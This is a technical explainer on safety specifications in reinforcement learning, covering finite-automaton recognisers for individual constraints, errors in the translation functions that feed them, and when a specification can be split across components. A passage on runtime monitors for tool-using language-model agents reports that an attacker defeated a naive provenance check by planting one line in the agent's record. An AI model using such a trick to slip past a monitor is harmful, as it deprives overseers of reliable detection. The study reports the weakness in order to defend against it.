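# Safety specifications built from several small constraint recognisers in reinforcement learning

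## Markov decision processes, constraints and finite automata

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts over time towards behaviour that earns more. Designers often want to rule out some behaviour however much reward it brings, so they write a safety specification, which states what the agent must not do. The specification can be a set of small constraints, each about one component of the system, such as a single robot joint or a single hazard in a room. Each constraint has its own recogniser, usually a finite automaton, which tracks events and enters a violation state when the agent breaks the constraint. During training, the agent receives the recognisers' current states as extra information, and the training algorithm either penalises violations or blocks actions that would cause them.

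In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Quint, Xu and colleagues applied this scheme to simulated robots, among other systems. One of their constraints forbids "dithering", in which a joint moves left, right, left, right, or the reverse. Each joint has its own copy of the constraint. A translation function turns the joint's continuous action into a "left" or "right" token, and the recogniser only needs to track how much of the forbidden pattern has occurred. Such checks take little computation, so they can run at every step, both in training and in deployment.

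### The decision process and its constraints

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for choosing the starting state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a model of the environment needs no record of the past. This is called the Markov property.

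A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the most general definition, in which a policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every finite history. A memoryless policy depends only on the last state of that history. It may still choose at random, but with the same probabilities whenever the agent is in the same state.

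To compare policies, one adds up rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do. Discounting favours early reward, sometimes strongly. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a target state. One action reaches the target immediately with probability one half and otherwise leaves the agent stuck elsewhere for good. The other leads to a waiting state from which each further step reaches the target with a small probability ε, so that arrival is certain in the long run. The first choice has a return of γ/(2(1−γ)), which is 4.5 for γ = 0.9. The second has a return of εγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)),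 or about 0.74 if ε is 0.01. By discounted return the gamble is far better, although it fails half the time and the patient choice never does.

A constrained MDP adds costs to this picture and keeps them apart from the reward. In the formulation that Quint and colleagues use, there are k cost functions c₁, …, cₖ and k limits d₁, …, dₖ, one pair per constraint. Each cost has its own discounted total, and the problem is to

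maximise J_r(π) subject to J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k,

which training algorithms often handle by turning the costs into adjustable penalties. The designer no longer has to decide how much reward a collision is worth. The designer decides how much collision is tolerable.

A limit on expected cost is weaker than a rule such as "never collide". Goodall and colleagues point out that it constrains only the average over many runs, so individual runs can still be unsafe. Discounting adds a second problem, because a policy can postpone its violations until they add almost nothing to the total. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1, a violation after a hundred steps adds less than 0.00003. A limit of exactly zero on a non-negative cost would solve both problems, but it would still require a precise definition of which histories count as violations.

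### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

In a small version of Pac-Man that Goodall and colleagues use for teaching, the player must never meet the ghost and must eventually collect the food. The first requirement is a safety property and the second a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction the form that the field still uses. It treats a property as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy it. A sequence that violates a safety property does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

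A bad prefix is a finite history that ends in irreparable failure. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives the example of a property satisfied only by the all-zeros and all-ones sequences. Any other sequence of zeros and ones contains a switch, and the part up to and including the first switch is a bad prefix. Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, and therefore no finite counterexamples, as Kupferman and Vardi note in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*. If Pac-Man is required to eat eventually, for example, a monitor cannot report a violation even after an hour without eating. The recognisers described here therefore detect safety violations, while the reward handles requirements that something eventually happen.

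Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement "only events of type A until an event of type B, and B must come" splits into "nothing other than A before B" and "B eventually happens". *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) bases a training method on this split. At each stage of a robot's task, the method extracts one condition that must keep holding and another that the robot must bring about to move on. Alpern and Schneider also showed that the intersection of safety properties is itself a safety property, so violations of a specification made of several "nevers" are still detectable.

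Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen collects divers. "After picking up a diver, surface eventually" is a liveness property. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) imposes a stricter rule, that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This is a safety property because the history becomes a bad prefix once the 30 steps have passed without the submarine surfacing.

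A machine can spot bad prefixes as they occur if it is able to remember enough about the past. The simplest such machine is the deterministic finite automaton, which has five parts, written (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is a finite alphabet of tokens.
- δ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of current state and token.
- q₀ is the state in which the automaton starts.
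- F is the set of accepting states.

Here the automaton accepts bad prefixes, so its accepting states are the violation states. Two states are enough for "never meet the ghost". The automaton stays in the first until it reads the token for meeting the ghost, then moves to the second and remains there. "Whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step" takes three states: no obligation, b due now, and violated. If a and b both hold when b is due, the automaton stays in the "b due now" state, because the old obligation has been met and a new one has begun.

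A regular safety property is a safety property whose bad prefixes a deterministic finite automaton can recognise exactly. Every safety property expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard formal language for statements with words such as "always" and "next", is regular. The Seaquest deadline is also regular, though Goodall and Belardinelli need an automaton with 31 states for it, most of them used only for counting. Rules that require counting without an upper bound are not regular. For example, "A robot must never have put down more boxes than it has picked up" is a safety property, but a finite set of states cannot represent every possible tally. Such a rule needs a more powerful machine, which Quint and colleagues remark their framework would accommodate.

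### Why a policy may need memory

In a finite MDP, some memoryless policy achieves at least as much discounted return as any policy that uses the whole history. This guarantee can fail when a safety rule depends on the past, as a corridor of five cells illustrates.

The cells, from left to right, are start, wet, plain, carpet and goal. A robot begins at start. At each step it may move left, move right or stay, and its moves always succeed. It earns a reward of 1 on entering the goal, which ends the run. The only safety rule is that the robot may not step on the carpet within two steps of standing on the wet cell. If it walks straight through, it reaches the carpet two steps after the wet cell and breaks the rule. If it waits once on the plain cell, it reaches the carpet three steps after the wet cell, which is allowed. The quickest safe route is therefore right, right, stay, right, right.

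Suppose that the policy depends only on the cell the robot is in. A policy that never reaches the plain cell never reaches the goal. For any other policy, let p be the probability of moving right from the plain cell, which must be the same on every visit and however long the robot has waited. If p is zero, the robot never crosses the carpet, so it never reaches the goal. If p is greater than zero, the robot can break the rule when it first reaches the plain cell. It was on the wet cell one step earlier, so moving right immediately breaks the rule, and the policy does this with probability p. Moving left does not help, because it returns the robot to the wet cell and restarts the wait. Therefore, no value of p gives both safety and arrival.

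Randomness can make violations rare, but it causes delay. The table covers policies that always move right except on the plain cell, where they move right with probability p and otherwise stay. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Behaviour on the plain cell | Probability of a violation | Average steps spent there | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.66 |
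| p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.38 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.07 |
| Always stay (p = 0) | 0 | no end | 0 |
| Wait exactly once, which needs memory | 0 | 2 | 0.66 |

Even if violations are allowed in one run out of ten, the best memoryless policy has a return of 0.38, whereas a policy with memory can wait exactly once and get 0.66 with no violations. Goodall and Belardinelli state that for regular safety properties more complex than simple invariants (rules such as "never meet the ghost"), a memoryless policy may be unable to reach the required level of safety, or may reach it only with a lower return.

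This does not contradict the theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which proves, under fairly general conditions, that if any policy satisfies the limits of a discounted constrained MDP, then some memoryless policy is optimal, provided it may randomise. The costs in that theorem depend only on the current state and action. In the corridor, "move right from the plain cell" is the same state and action whether the robot has just left the wet cell or has waited, so a cost function that penalises the forbidden move also penalises the permitted one. The theorem therefore does not apply to the rule about the wet cell, because that rule cannot be written as a cost when the cell is the only state.

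The same problem arises with rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the task of going from one place to another and back again, where the right reward at a point along the way depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on. Memory can matter even when each violation is visible in the current state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) considers a limit on the probability that a run ever violates a constraint. A policy that respects such a limit generally depends on the history, because the limit applies to the whole run. After a run's first violation, further violations don't add to that probability, so the right action can depend on whether a violation has already happened.

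The only extra information the corridor robot needs on the plain cell is whether it was on the wet cell one step ago. An augmented MDP includes this information in the state by adding the recogniser's state to the robot's position. The policy "stay if it was, move right if it was not" is then memoryless, never breaks the rule, and reaches the goal in five steps.

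## A recogniser for one small constraint

In their 2019 paper, which they revised in 2020, Quint and colleagues gave the first full statement of a general way to supply the memory that history-dependent safety rules require. For each constraint, every time step involves the same operations:

- A translation function T turns the latest transition, from state s through action a to state s′, into a token: σ = T(s, a, s′).
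- The recogniser moves from its current state q to a new state on reading the token: q′ = δ(q, σ).
- A cost assignment G puts a price on the new recogniser state: c = G(q′).

In the simplest case, G charges 1 for the violation state and 0 for all the others.

The paper writes the resulting cost as a function of a single transition, c(s, a, s′), the usual form in a constrained MDP. But the cost also depends on q, so, as with the rule about the wet cell, it is a function of one transition only if the state includes q. Bienhoff (2020), in *Formal Language Constraints in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied the framework to a simulated car and made this dependence explicit by writing the recogniser as a function of its current state and the incoming token. Quint's doctoral dissertation, *Making Deep Neural Networks Trustworthy* (2025), also works within the framework,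 using the automaton's state as extra input for the agent, as a basis for costs and as a way to restrict actions.

### The no-dithering automaton

With ℓ for a left token and r for a right token, the histories that break the no-dithering constraint match the regular expression

.*((ℓr)² | (rℓ)²)

Here ".*" stands for any sequence of tokens, including none. The bar means "or", and the exponent means the pair occurs twice in a row. A history matches if its last four tokens are left, right, left, right or the reverse.

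After each token, the automaton needs to store only the alternating run at the end of the history, because nothing before that run can become part of the forbidden pattern. The run can be empty, or it can have one, two or three tokens and end in either direction. That gives seven ordinary states, and an eighth records the violation. In the table, each state's name spells out the run so far.

| Current state | After a left token | After a right token | After any other token |
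|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | R | Start |
| L | L | LR | Start |
| LR | LRL | R | Start |
| LRL | L | **Violation** | Start |
| R | RL | R | Start |
| RL | L | RLR | Start |
| RLR | **Violation** | R | Start |

On the sequence left, left, right, left, right, the automaton passes through L, L, LR and LRL, then enters the violation state on the fifth move. The repeated "left" at the beginning does not stop the automaton from detecting the pattern, because the second "left" can start it. The sequence right, left, right, right, left takes the automaton through R, RL, RLR, R and RL. After the third move it is one move from a violation, but the repeated "right" breaks the alternation.

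Diagrams of automata often leave out some arrows, and Quint and colleagues use the convention that a missing arrow leads back to the start state. This works for a pause but not for a repeated move, so the diagram has to include the arrows for repeated moves. If the second "left" in the first sequence sent the automaton back to the start, it would then pass through R, RL and RLR and miss the violation.

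A designer must also decide what happens after a violation. The automata for bad prefixes described earlier stay in the violation state permanently, since the history can't be repaired. Quint and colleagues reset the automaton to its start state so that it can detect further violations in the same run. With resets, eight alternating moves count as two violations, one at the fourth move and one at the eighth. The regular expression matches five times, at every move from the fourth to the eighth. Violation counts for the same constraint and identical behaviour can therefore differ considerably between studies.

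The last column of the table shows a gap in the rule. An agent that moves left and right, pauses for one step, and moves left and right again does not violate it. The automaton implements the expression correctly, but the expression only approximates what people mean by dithering.

### What the other constraints read

Quint and colleagues defined several more constraints, for Atari games, simulated robot limbs and Safety Gym, where simulated robots carry out tasks among hazards.

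| Constraint | What the translation function reads | What breaks the constraint | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated moves (Atari) | The chosen action | Four moves in a row in one direction | Style |
| Hazard distance (Safety Gym) | Distance to a hazard, in ten bands | Getting into the hazard | Safety |
| Paddle and ball (Breakout) | Horizontal gap between paddle and ball, and the action | More than 10 pixels off for three steps without a corrective move | Style |
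| Nearest bullet (Space Invaders) | Direction of the nearest bullet and its distance, in three bands | A bullet within 12 pixels and no move to dodge it | Safety of the player's ship |
| Joint effort (Reacher, a robot arm) | Size of the joint forces, in increments of 0.2 | A total above 4.0 over three steps | Safety, if such forces would damage a real arm |

Some of these constraints concern style rather than safety. A spaceship that dithers in a video game harms no one, and keeping the paddle under the ball is advice on how to play. Such constraints test whether the method can make an agent follow a rule that is not part of its reward, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents harm. The same rule can be a safety constraint in another setting. Bienhoff uses a dithering constraint to stop a car from jerking its wheel left and right several times a second, which is a safety matter for anyone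 in the car.

A small constraint can still have a long description. In Seaquest, the submarine also moves vertically and diagonally, so the two-dimensional version of the dithering rule forbids any sequence of up to four moves that ends where it began. A script generated the 7,320-character regular expression for this rule. The effort constraint can require many states, because a finite automaton can only add numbers by having a state for each possible result. If the effort in one step can take eleven values, from 0 to 2, then the automaton must store the previous two values to compute a three-step total, which may take up to 121 states.

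In most of these cases, the difficult processing happens in the translation function. For Breakout, this function locates the ball and the paddle in the image, checks the gap and the action, and outputs one of three tokens, so the recogniser only has to count to three.

### When the translation function has a memory

A designer can also put part of the memory in the translation function. In the corridor, for example, the translation function could run its own timer and output "too soon" when the robot moves onto the carpet within two steps of the wet cell. The recogniser would then need only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated".

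This brings back the original problem, although it looks simpler. Suppose the agent's input is the robot's cell and the recogniser's state. On the plain cell, that input is "plain, no violation yet" whether the robot has just left the wet cell or has already waited. The timer distinguishes the two situations, but the agent cannot observe it, so a memoryless policy fails as before.

The agent's input must therefore include the translation function's memory as well as the recogniser's state, unless the environment's state already contains the same information. It does in Space Invaders, where the translation function needs more than one image to identify bullets travelling downwards, and the agents receive the last four frames as their state. Where the environment doesn't supply the information, the cleanest remedy is to move the memory into the recogniser, whose state is easy to pass on and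 inspect.

### When the token is wrong

A correct automaton gives wrong answers if it receives wrong tokens. Suppose that a joint moves left, right, left, right, and the first "right" is so slight that the translation function labels it "left". The automaton reads left, left, left, right and finishes in state LR, two moves short of detecting a violation that has already happened. An error can also create a false alarm. If the joint moves left, right, right, right and the translation function labels the third move "left", the automaton reports dithering that never occurred.

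Even a low error rate per token adds up over a pattern. If each token is wrong independently with a probability of 5%, all four tokens of a real violation are correct with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The automaton therefore misses nearly one in five violations at the step where they occur. If the dithering continues, the automaton soon detects it, because only the last few tokens affect its state. Errors can last longer with a rule such as "do not enter the laboratory before picking up a badge", where one false "badge" token puts the recogniser in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

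*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of translation errors. It checks recorded runs of language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as "send money" or "delete file", against five rules. Each rule requires some form of approval before a risky type of action. The rules are temporal-logic formulas rather than finite automata, but they also depend on a translation step, which here searches tool names for keywords. One keyword for approval was "ack", which matched parts of unrelated tool names in tasks that used Slack, the messaging service. The translation step also mistook some calls that only looked up information for approvals or financial actions. With these errors, the rules flagged 61.6% of successful attacks and 31.7% of harmless runs. After the researchers corrected the keywords, without changing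 the formulas, the rules flagged 70.1% and 29.3% respectively.

An attacker may also cause such errors deliberately. One check in the same study examined where a payee's details came from. An attacker could defeat a naive version of this check by planting a single line in the record, and this worked in 94 to 99% of the runs that it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by tying the information to the lookup that produced it, with no loss of detection.

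Errors in the translation function can be hard to spot in a table of results. Quint and colleagues report 0.00 violations per 100 steps of the nearest-bullet constraint in Space Invaders, even for an agent trained without any constraint. This is surprising in a game where bullets are the main danger. The agent may have almost always dodged in time, or the translation function may have failed to detect the dangerous cases. There is some reason to suspect the translation function, because the paper describes the tokens as giving only the bullet's direction and distance, while the rule also depends on whether the ship moved. A simple test would be to run the recogniser on a few recorded violations and check that it detects them.

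If errors are unavoidable, the recogniser can work with probabilities. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies reward machines, which are automata that output rewards instead of detecting violations. Its method, Prob-IRM, estimates the probability of each event from the sensor readings and uses these estimates to maintain a probability for every state of the machine, instead of committing to a single current state. For the misread joint above, with a 5% error rate and both directions equally likely beforehand, this approach would put the probability of dithering at 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4%, whereas an ordinary automaton would report no violation. Someone still has to decide what probability should trigger a response.

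In Parac and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines, and better than agents that summarised the history with a recurrent neural network. The results show that agents can learn from noisy labels, but not how many safety violations a probabilistic recogniser would miss, because the tasks were about earning reward.

### Where recognisers come from

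People wrote most of the recognisers so far by hand, listing the states and transitions. This gives full control and is quick when there are only a few states. Bienhoff built three for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simplest has two states and registers a violation whenever the car steers right when instructed to turn left, or left when instructed to turn right. A looser version has five states and tolerates one slight turn in the wrong direction, but not two in a row.

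The dithering recogniser for the car has nine states, numbered from −4 to 4, and the states at both ends are violations. The translation function turns the steering angle into a token, a whole number from −3 (sharp left) to 3 (sharp right). If the steering stays on the same side or passes through zero, the new state is the token. If it switches sides, the new state is the token minus the old state, capped at −4 and 4. The recogniser can therefore detect both a series of mild swings and a single violent one. Four slight turns, left, right, left and right, take it from 0 to −1, 2, −3 and then 4, a violation. A moderate left followed by a moderate right takes it from 0 to −2 and then 4, reaching a violation in two steps.

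Mistakes are also easy to make when writing automata by hand. Under the rule just given, a moderate left followed by a slight left should lead from −2 to −1. The thesis's transition table has 4 for that entry, so gently straightening the wheel would count as a violation. The mirror-image entry for the right side is correct. The error may only be a misprint, but even this small automaton, with nine states and seven tokens, has 63 entries to check.

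Compiling the automaton from a formula in temporal logic avoids this kind of slip. One common technique tracks what remains to be satisfied after each token. With the earlier rule "whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step", a token in which a holds leaves "b must hold now, and the rule continues to apply". If the next token contains b but not a, only the original rule remains. If it lacks b, no continuation can satisfy the formula. Each distinct remainder becomes a state, which gives the three-state automaton described earlier.

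*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a modern translation of this sort. It labels every state with the formulas that remain and constructs a state only when the agent's run reaches it, so it can handle specifications whose complete automaton would be too large to build in advance. The method is meant to let one agent follow many instructions without retraining, but the same tools can compile safety rules. Compilation guarantees only that the automaton matches the formula. The formula may still not express what the designer wanted, and someone still has to write the translation function.

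A third source is data. Abate, Almulla and colleagues, in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, start from records of what an agent did and when it received a reward. They treat the automaton's state as a hidden variable, estimate how it changes with a standard statistical algorithm, and then extract a deterministic automaton. The user must set an upper limit on the number of states. The result is small enough for a person to read and check. Prob-IRM also learns its machines from records, and it handles noisy ones by balancing simplicity against fit, so it can leave a doubtful record unexplained if explaining it would complicate the machine.

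Learning an automaton is useful when no one can state the rule precisely, but it suits safety less well than tasks. To learn where the violation state belongs, the algorithm needs examples of violations, and the automaton may be wrong about any sequence of events that the data do not cover. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) also uses good and bad examples, but to learn cost functions instead of automata. Each function scores the current state and the proposed action. Because the state in a dialogue is the whole text so far, the function can take history into account without a recogniser. However, this leaves no short list of states and transitions for a person to check.

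### One automaton per rule for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply the same design to language-model agents, where the tokens come from tool calls. The closest match is *PrefixGuard* (2026), a method that warns of failures while an agent is still working. *PrefixGuard* expresses safety rules for two benchmarks in temporal logic and gives each rule its own automaton. Each automaton has two to four states, including a permanent violation state, and the monitor raises an alert as soon as an automaton enters that state. The automata are not used to train the agent.

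Tool calls are hard to represent with a finite alphabet because they contain names, addresses and amounts. A rule such as "reply only to the person whose message you looked up" requires the machine to remember a particular value. *Sapien* (2026), a system that enforces policies on tool calls, handles this by pairing each automaton state with the values stored so far. Its patterns describe permitted sequences of calls, rather than forbidden ones as in the dithering rule, and it denies any call that fits none of them. This is safer when the designer has overlooked something, but it may also block harmless behaviour.

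The translation step is also harder, since much of the agent's input is ordinary prose. *MENTOR* (2026) turns written manuals into temporal-logic rules and checks calls against them with a deterministic program, but relies on a language model to label the task and some of the tool outputs. A mistake by that model has the same effect as a misread joint movement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such safeguards, therefore states its strict guarantees relative to a fixed set of yes-or-no judgements about each action, and explicitly does not promise "universal semantic safety".

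## Splitting a safety specification into separate constraints

A designer who gives every joint or hazard its own recogniser assumes that the separate constraints together forbid exactly what the full safety specification forbids. This is true for some specifications, but with others the system can violate the full specification even when every recogniser works correctly.

### When a specification splits

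Suppose that a system has n components and that each produces one token at every step. Let K be the set of complete runs that the specification allows. The projection of K onto component i, written Pᵢ(K), contains the token sequences that remain when one deletes everything except component i's tokens. The specification splits if

K = {w : Pᵢ(w) ∈ Pᵢ(K) for every i}.

The specification allows a run exactly when each component's part of the run also occurs in some acceptable run, which can be a different run for each component.

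Half of this equation always holds, because the parts of an acceptable run are in the projections by definition, so the projections never reject an acceptable run. The equation fails when different components' parts, taken from different acceptable runs, combine into a run that the specification forbids.

The test comes from the control theory of machines that move between discrete states, such as production lines. In *On Conditional Decomposability*, Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen (2012) call a specification decomposable if it passes this test. They prove that if any set of one-component rules reproduces the specification exactly, then the projections also do, and they are the tightest rules that do.

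In their version, a component's record omits the steps at which nothing visible to it happened. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, keeps an entry for every step, as the definition above does. Keeping every step suits an MDP, where every recogniser moves once per step, and it can change whether a specification splits. For example, "Robot 1 moves only on odd steps and robot 2 only on even steps" splits if each recogniser counts steps, but not if each one reads only a list of its own robot's moves.

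A specification that limits the speed of each joint can be split into one constraint per joint, because it requires nothing beyond the separate limits. The rule "two robots must never be in the same cell" cannot be split into one constraint per robot. In a building with ten cells, this rule allows 90 of the 100 pairs of positions. Each robot may be in any cell as long as the other is elsewhere, so the rule's projections onto the individual robots forbid nothing and allow all ten collisions.

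A specification often can't be split if its parts are joined by "or". In *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021) give an example that can be split, "output 1 eventually occurs, and output 2 eventually follows every request". If "or" replaces "and", each half may fail as long as the other holds, so the projections accept every run. A safety rule such as "at least one of the two brakes must be on" can't be split for the same reason.

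Quint and colleagues used constraints of both kinds. The dithering rule splits by joint, but the effort limit applies to the sum over all joints, so one recogniser has to read all of them. In Safety Gym, their translation function takes the maximum over all hazard sensors. A limit on that maximum can be split by sensor, because the largest reading stays below a threshold exactly when every reading does. They could therefore have used one recogniser per sensor, but chose a single one for all hazards.

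### A shared power budget

Two joints share one power supply. At each step they use x and y units, both whole numbers from 0 to 10, and x + y must be at most 10. This limit allows 66 of the 121 possible pairs. Either joint may use all 10 units while the other uses none, so the projection onto each joint allows every value from 0 to 10. Together, the two projections allow all 121 pairs, including the 55 that overload the supply.

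The designer can instead choose separate limits that are always safe. If x may reach a and y may reach b, both can happen in the same step, so a + b must be at most 10. These limits allow (a + 1)(b + 1) pairs. The best choice, 5 and 5, allows 36, while 4 and 6 allow 35. Choosing some other set of values for each joint does no better, since safety depends only on the largest value allowed for each. Even the best limits therefore exclude 30 of the 66 acceptable pairs, such as 6 and 0.

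The loss grows quickly with the number of joints that share the 10 units.

| Joints | Combinations within the budget | Kept by the best separate limits | Share kept | Overloads that the projections let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 36 | 55% | 55 |
| 3 | 286 | 80 | 28% | 1,045 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 144 | 14% | 13,640 |
| 6 | 8,008 | 324 | 4% | 1,763,553 |

The loss disappears if a coordinator announces an allowance t to both recognisers at each step. Joint 1's recogniser checks that x is at most t, and joint 2's checks that y is at most 10 − t. No combination that passes both checks overloads the supply, and the coordinator can permit any of the 66 acceptable pairs by choosing a suitable t. Each recogniser now reads the allowance as well as its own joint.

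Komenda and colleagues study a general repair of this kind, in which the components share enough of their events for the specification to pass the test. Sharing every event always works, but it undoes the split. Finding the smallest sufficient set of shared events is NP-hard, so their algorithm adds events one at a time and may add more than necessary. Another option is to keep the specification whole and divide only the monitoring. In *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014), each component has a monitor that receives only local events, although the specification may concern several components.

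### Running the test

A specification can be checked against the definition directly by computing its projections, recombining them and comparing the result with the original. Finkbeiner and colleagues give an algorithm that does this, but it becomes impractical for large automata. Projection alone can increase the number of states exponentially. Komenda and colleagues cite an automaton with r states whose projection needs 3·2^(r−2) − 1 states, which is 786,431 for r = 20.

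Their own algorithm avoids computing projections. It runs two copies of the automaton side by side, one for each component. The copies must agree on the events that both components observe, but each can freely insert the other component's private events. The algorithm then searches for a run that both copies accept and the original rejects. The running time grows with the size of the alphabet and the cube of the number of states. For n components, n such searches are enough.

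In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) apply the test to teams of learning agents. They project the reward machine for the team's task onto the events each agent can observe. If the task can be split this way, each agent trains alone on its own projected reward machine. When two agents had to learn to meet, this method took less than a tenth of the training a central learner needed.

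The test can be too strict, because it counts orders of events that the environment cannot produce. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, give the example of two agents in a flooding building. The first must close a pipe and unlock a door, and the second must then go through the door and start a generator. Starting the generator before the pipe is closed is unsafe. The order "door, generator, pipe" completes both agents' own tasks but fails the team's, so the test rejects the split. However, a one-way ramp stops the first agent from returning to the pipe after unlocking the door, so this order cannot occur. A relaxed test that ignores impossible orders accepts the split.

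That result concerns rewards and does not carry over to safety. The agents can still unlock the door and start the generator while the pipe is open. The team's reward machine then enters its unsafe state, but neither agent's own machine registers a failure, and the second agent receives its reward. This still passes the relaxed test because the first agent never finishes, so the two tasks are not both complete. A test for safety specifications has to compare the runs forbidden by the whole specification with those forbidden by its parts, rather than comparing the runs they reward.

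### Why separate recognisers can be late

Splitting a specification into separate rules can affect when a violation is detected, even if the rules together are exactly equivalent to the specification. Suppose the specification is a list of safety rules that must all hold, and each rule has a recogniser that detects all of its bad prefixes as they occur.

These recognisers never raise a false alarm, because if no continuation of a history can satisfy one of the rules, no continuation can satisfy all of them. They also eventually detect every violation. A run that violates the specification violates at least one rule, and because that rule is a safety property, the run has a finite bad prefix for it. The rule's recogniser enters its violation state by the end of that prefix.

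A history can be a bad prefix for the whole list of rules before it is a bad prefix for any single rule. *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (2009) describes a chemical reactor in which the controller must open the water valve after opening the catalyst valve. Suppose that it must do so at the next step, that another rule requires it to sound a siren at that same step, and that it can do only one thing per step. Once the controller opens the catalyst valve, it will have to break at least one rule at the next step. The recogniser for the water rule reports nothing yet, because the controller can still open the water valve, and the recogniser for the siren rule reports nothing, because the controller can still sound the siren. The separate recognisers therefore raise the alarm one step late. A single automaton for both rules can raise it when the catalyst valve opens,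 or warn beforehand that opening the valve leads to a violation.

If the rules required both b and c exactly ten steps after a, the alarm could come ten steps late. With finite automata, this delay always has a limit. The recognisers cannot be in the same combination of states twice after a violation becomes inevitable and before one of them detects it. If they were, the tokens between the two occasions could repeat forever without a violation, so the violation would not have been inevitable. The delay is therefore no longer than the number of combinations.

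This limit requires recognisers that read every relevant token. Bollig describes a system whose monitor cannot observe an error but can observe a signal that always eventually follows it. The monitor detects every error, but the signal's delay has no upper limit.

A badly constructed recogniser for a single rule can also detect violations late. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) gives a formula that no run can satisfy, yet the monitor generated automatically from it waits for up to two actions before rejecting. The procedure in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) detects only "informative" bad prefixes, which are easily checked proofs of a violation. According to the paper, almost all methods for monitoring real-time rules have this limitation.

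Splitting does not delay detection if the rules read disjoint components and the components' tokens can occur in any combination. If a history is not a bad prefix for any rule, each component has a continuation that satisfies its own rule. Because the tokens can occur in any combination, these continuations can happen together, one token from each at every step. The combined continuation satisfies every rule, so the history is not a bad prefix for the whole specification. Therefore, when a history first becomes a bad prefix for the whole specification, it also becomes one for some rule, and that rule's recogniser detects it immediately.

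Both conditions matter. The reactor's rules are not about disjoint components, because they read the same sequence of actions. The other condition fails if two robots must each be charging at the next step but their building has only one charger. Each rule reads only its own robot, but the tokens "robot 1 charging" and "robot 2 charging" cannot occur together, so a violation is certain and neither recogniser detects this.

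Komenda and colleagues give a more abstract example. One component reads the events a, b and d, and the other reads a, c and d. After the sequence c, a, c, b, the first component has recorded a, b and the second has recorded c, a, c. Each record could come from an acceptable run, but the full sequence cannot be extended into one.

### Ways of splitting

Designers can divide a specification along several lines, and each tends to miss something different.

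| One constraint for each | Example | The split is exact if | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | No dithering in the elbow | The rules concern joints one at a time | Totals over all joints |
| Hazard | Do not touch hazard 2 | Any contact counts as a violation | Limits on total exposure |
| Adversary | Never meet the red ghost | Any meeting counts as a violation | Two ghosts closing in from both sides |
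| Region | Drive slowly in the ward | The rule depends only on events inside the region | Histories that cross a boundary |
| Agent | Robot 1 keeps to its own corridor | No agent's duties depend on what the others do | Collisions, and the order of the agents' actions |
| Rule | No one takes a lock that another holds | The specification is the list of rules | Anything that no rule mentions |

Splitting by rule is the most flexible option because a rule can depend on any number of components. Shields, which filter an agent's actions, can also be built separately for each adversary, region or agent. But this requires more than a specification that can be split. For example, an agent that can escape either of two ghosts alone may not be able to escape both at once.

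Di Stefano (2025), in *Execution and monitoring of HOA automata with HOAX*, splits a specification by both rule and component. N threads of a program compete for N locks under two rules: a thread may not take a lock that another thread holds, and every lock must be free by the end. Each rule has a separate automaton for every pair of thread and lock, which makes 2N² automata with three states each. These were faster than a single monitor written with another tool, PyContract, when there were two or four threads, but slower when there were eight threads and therefore 128 automata. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because the two programs differ in other ways and HOAX runs its automata one after another.

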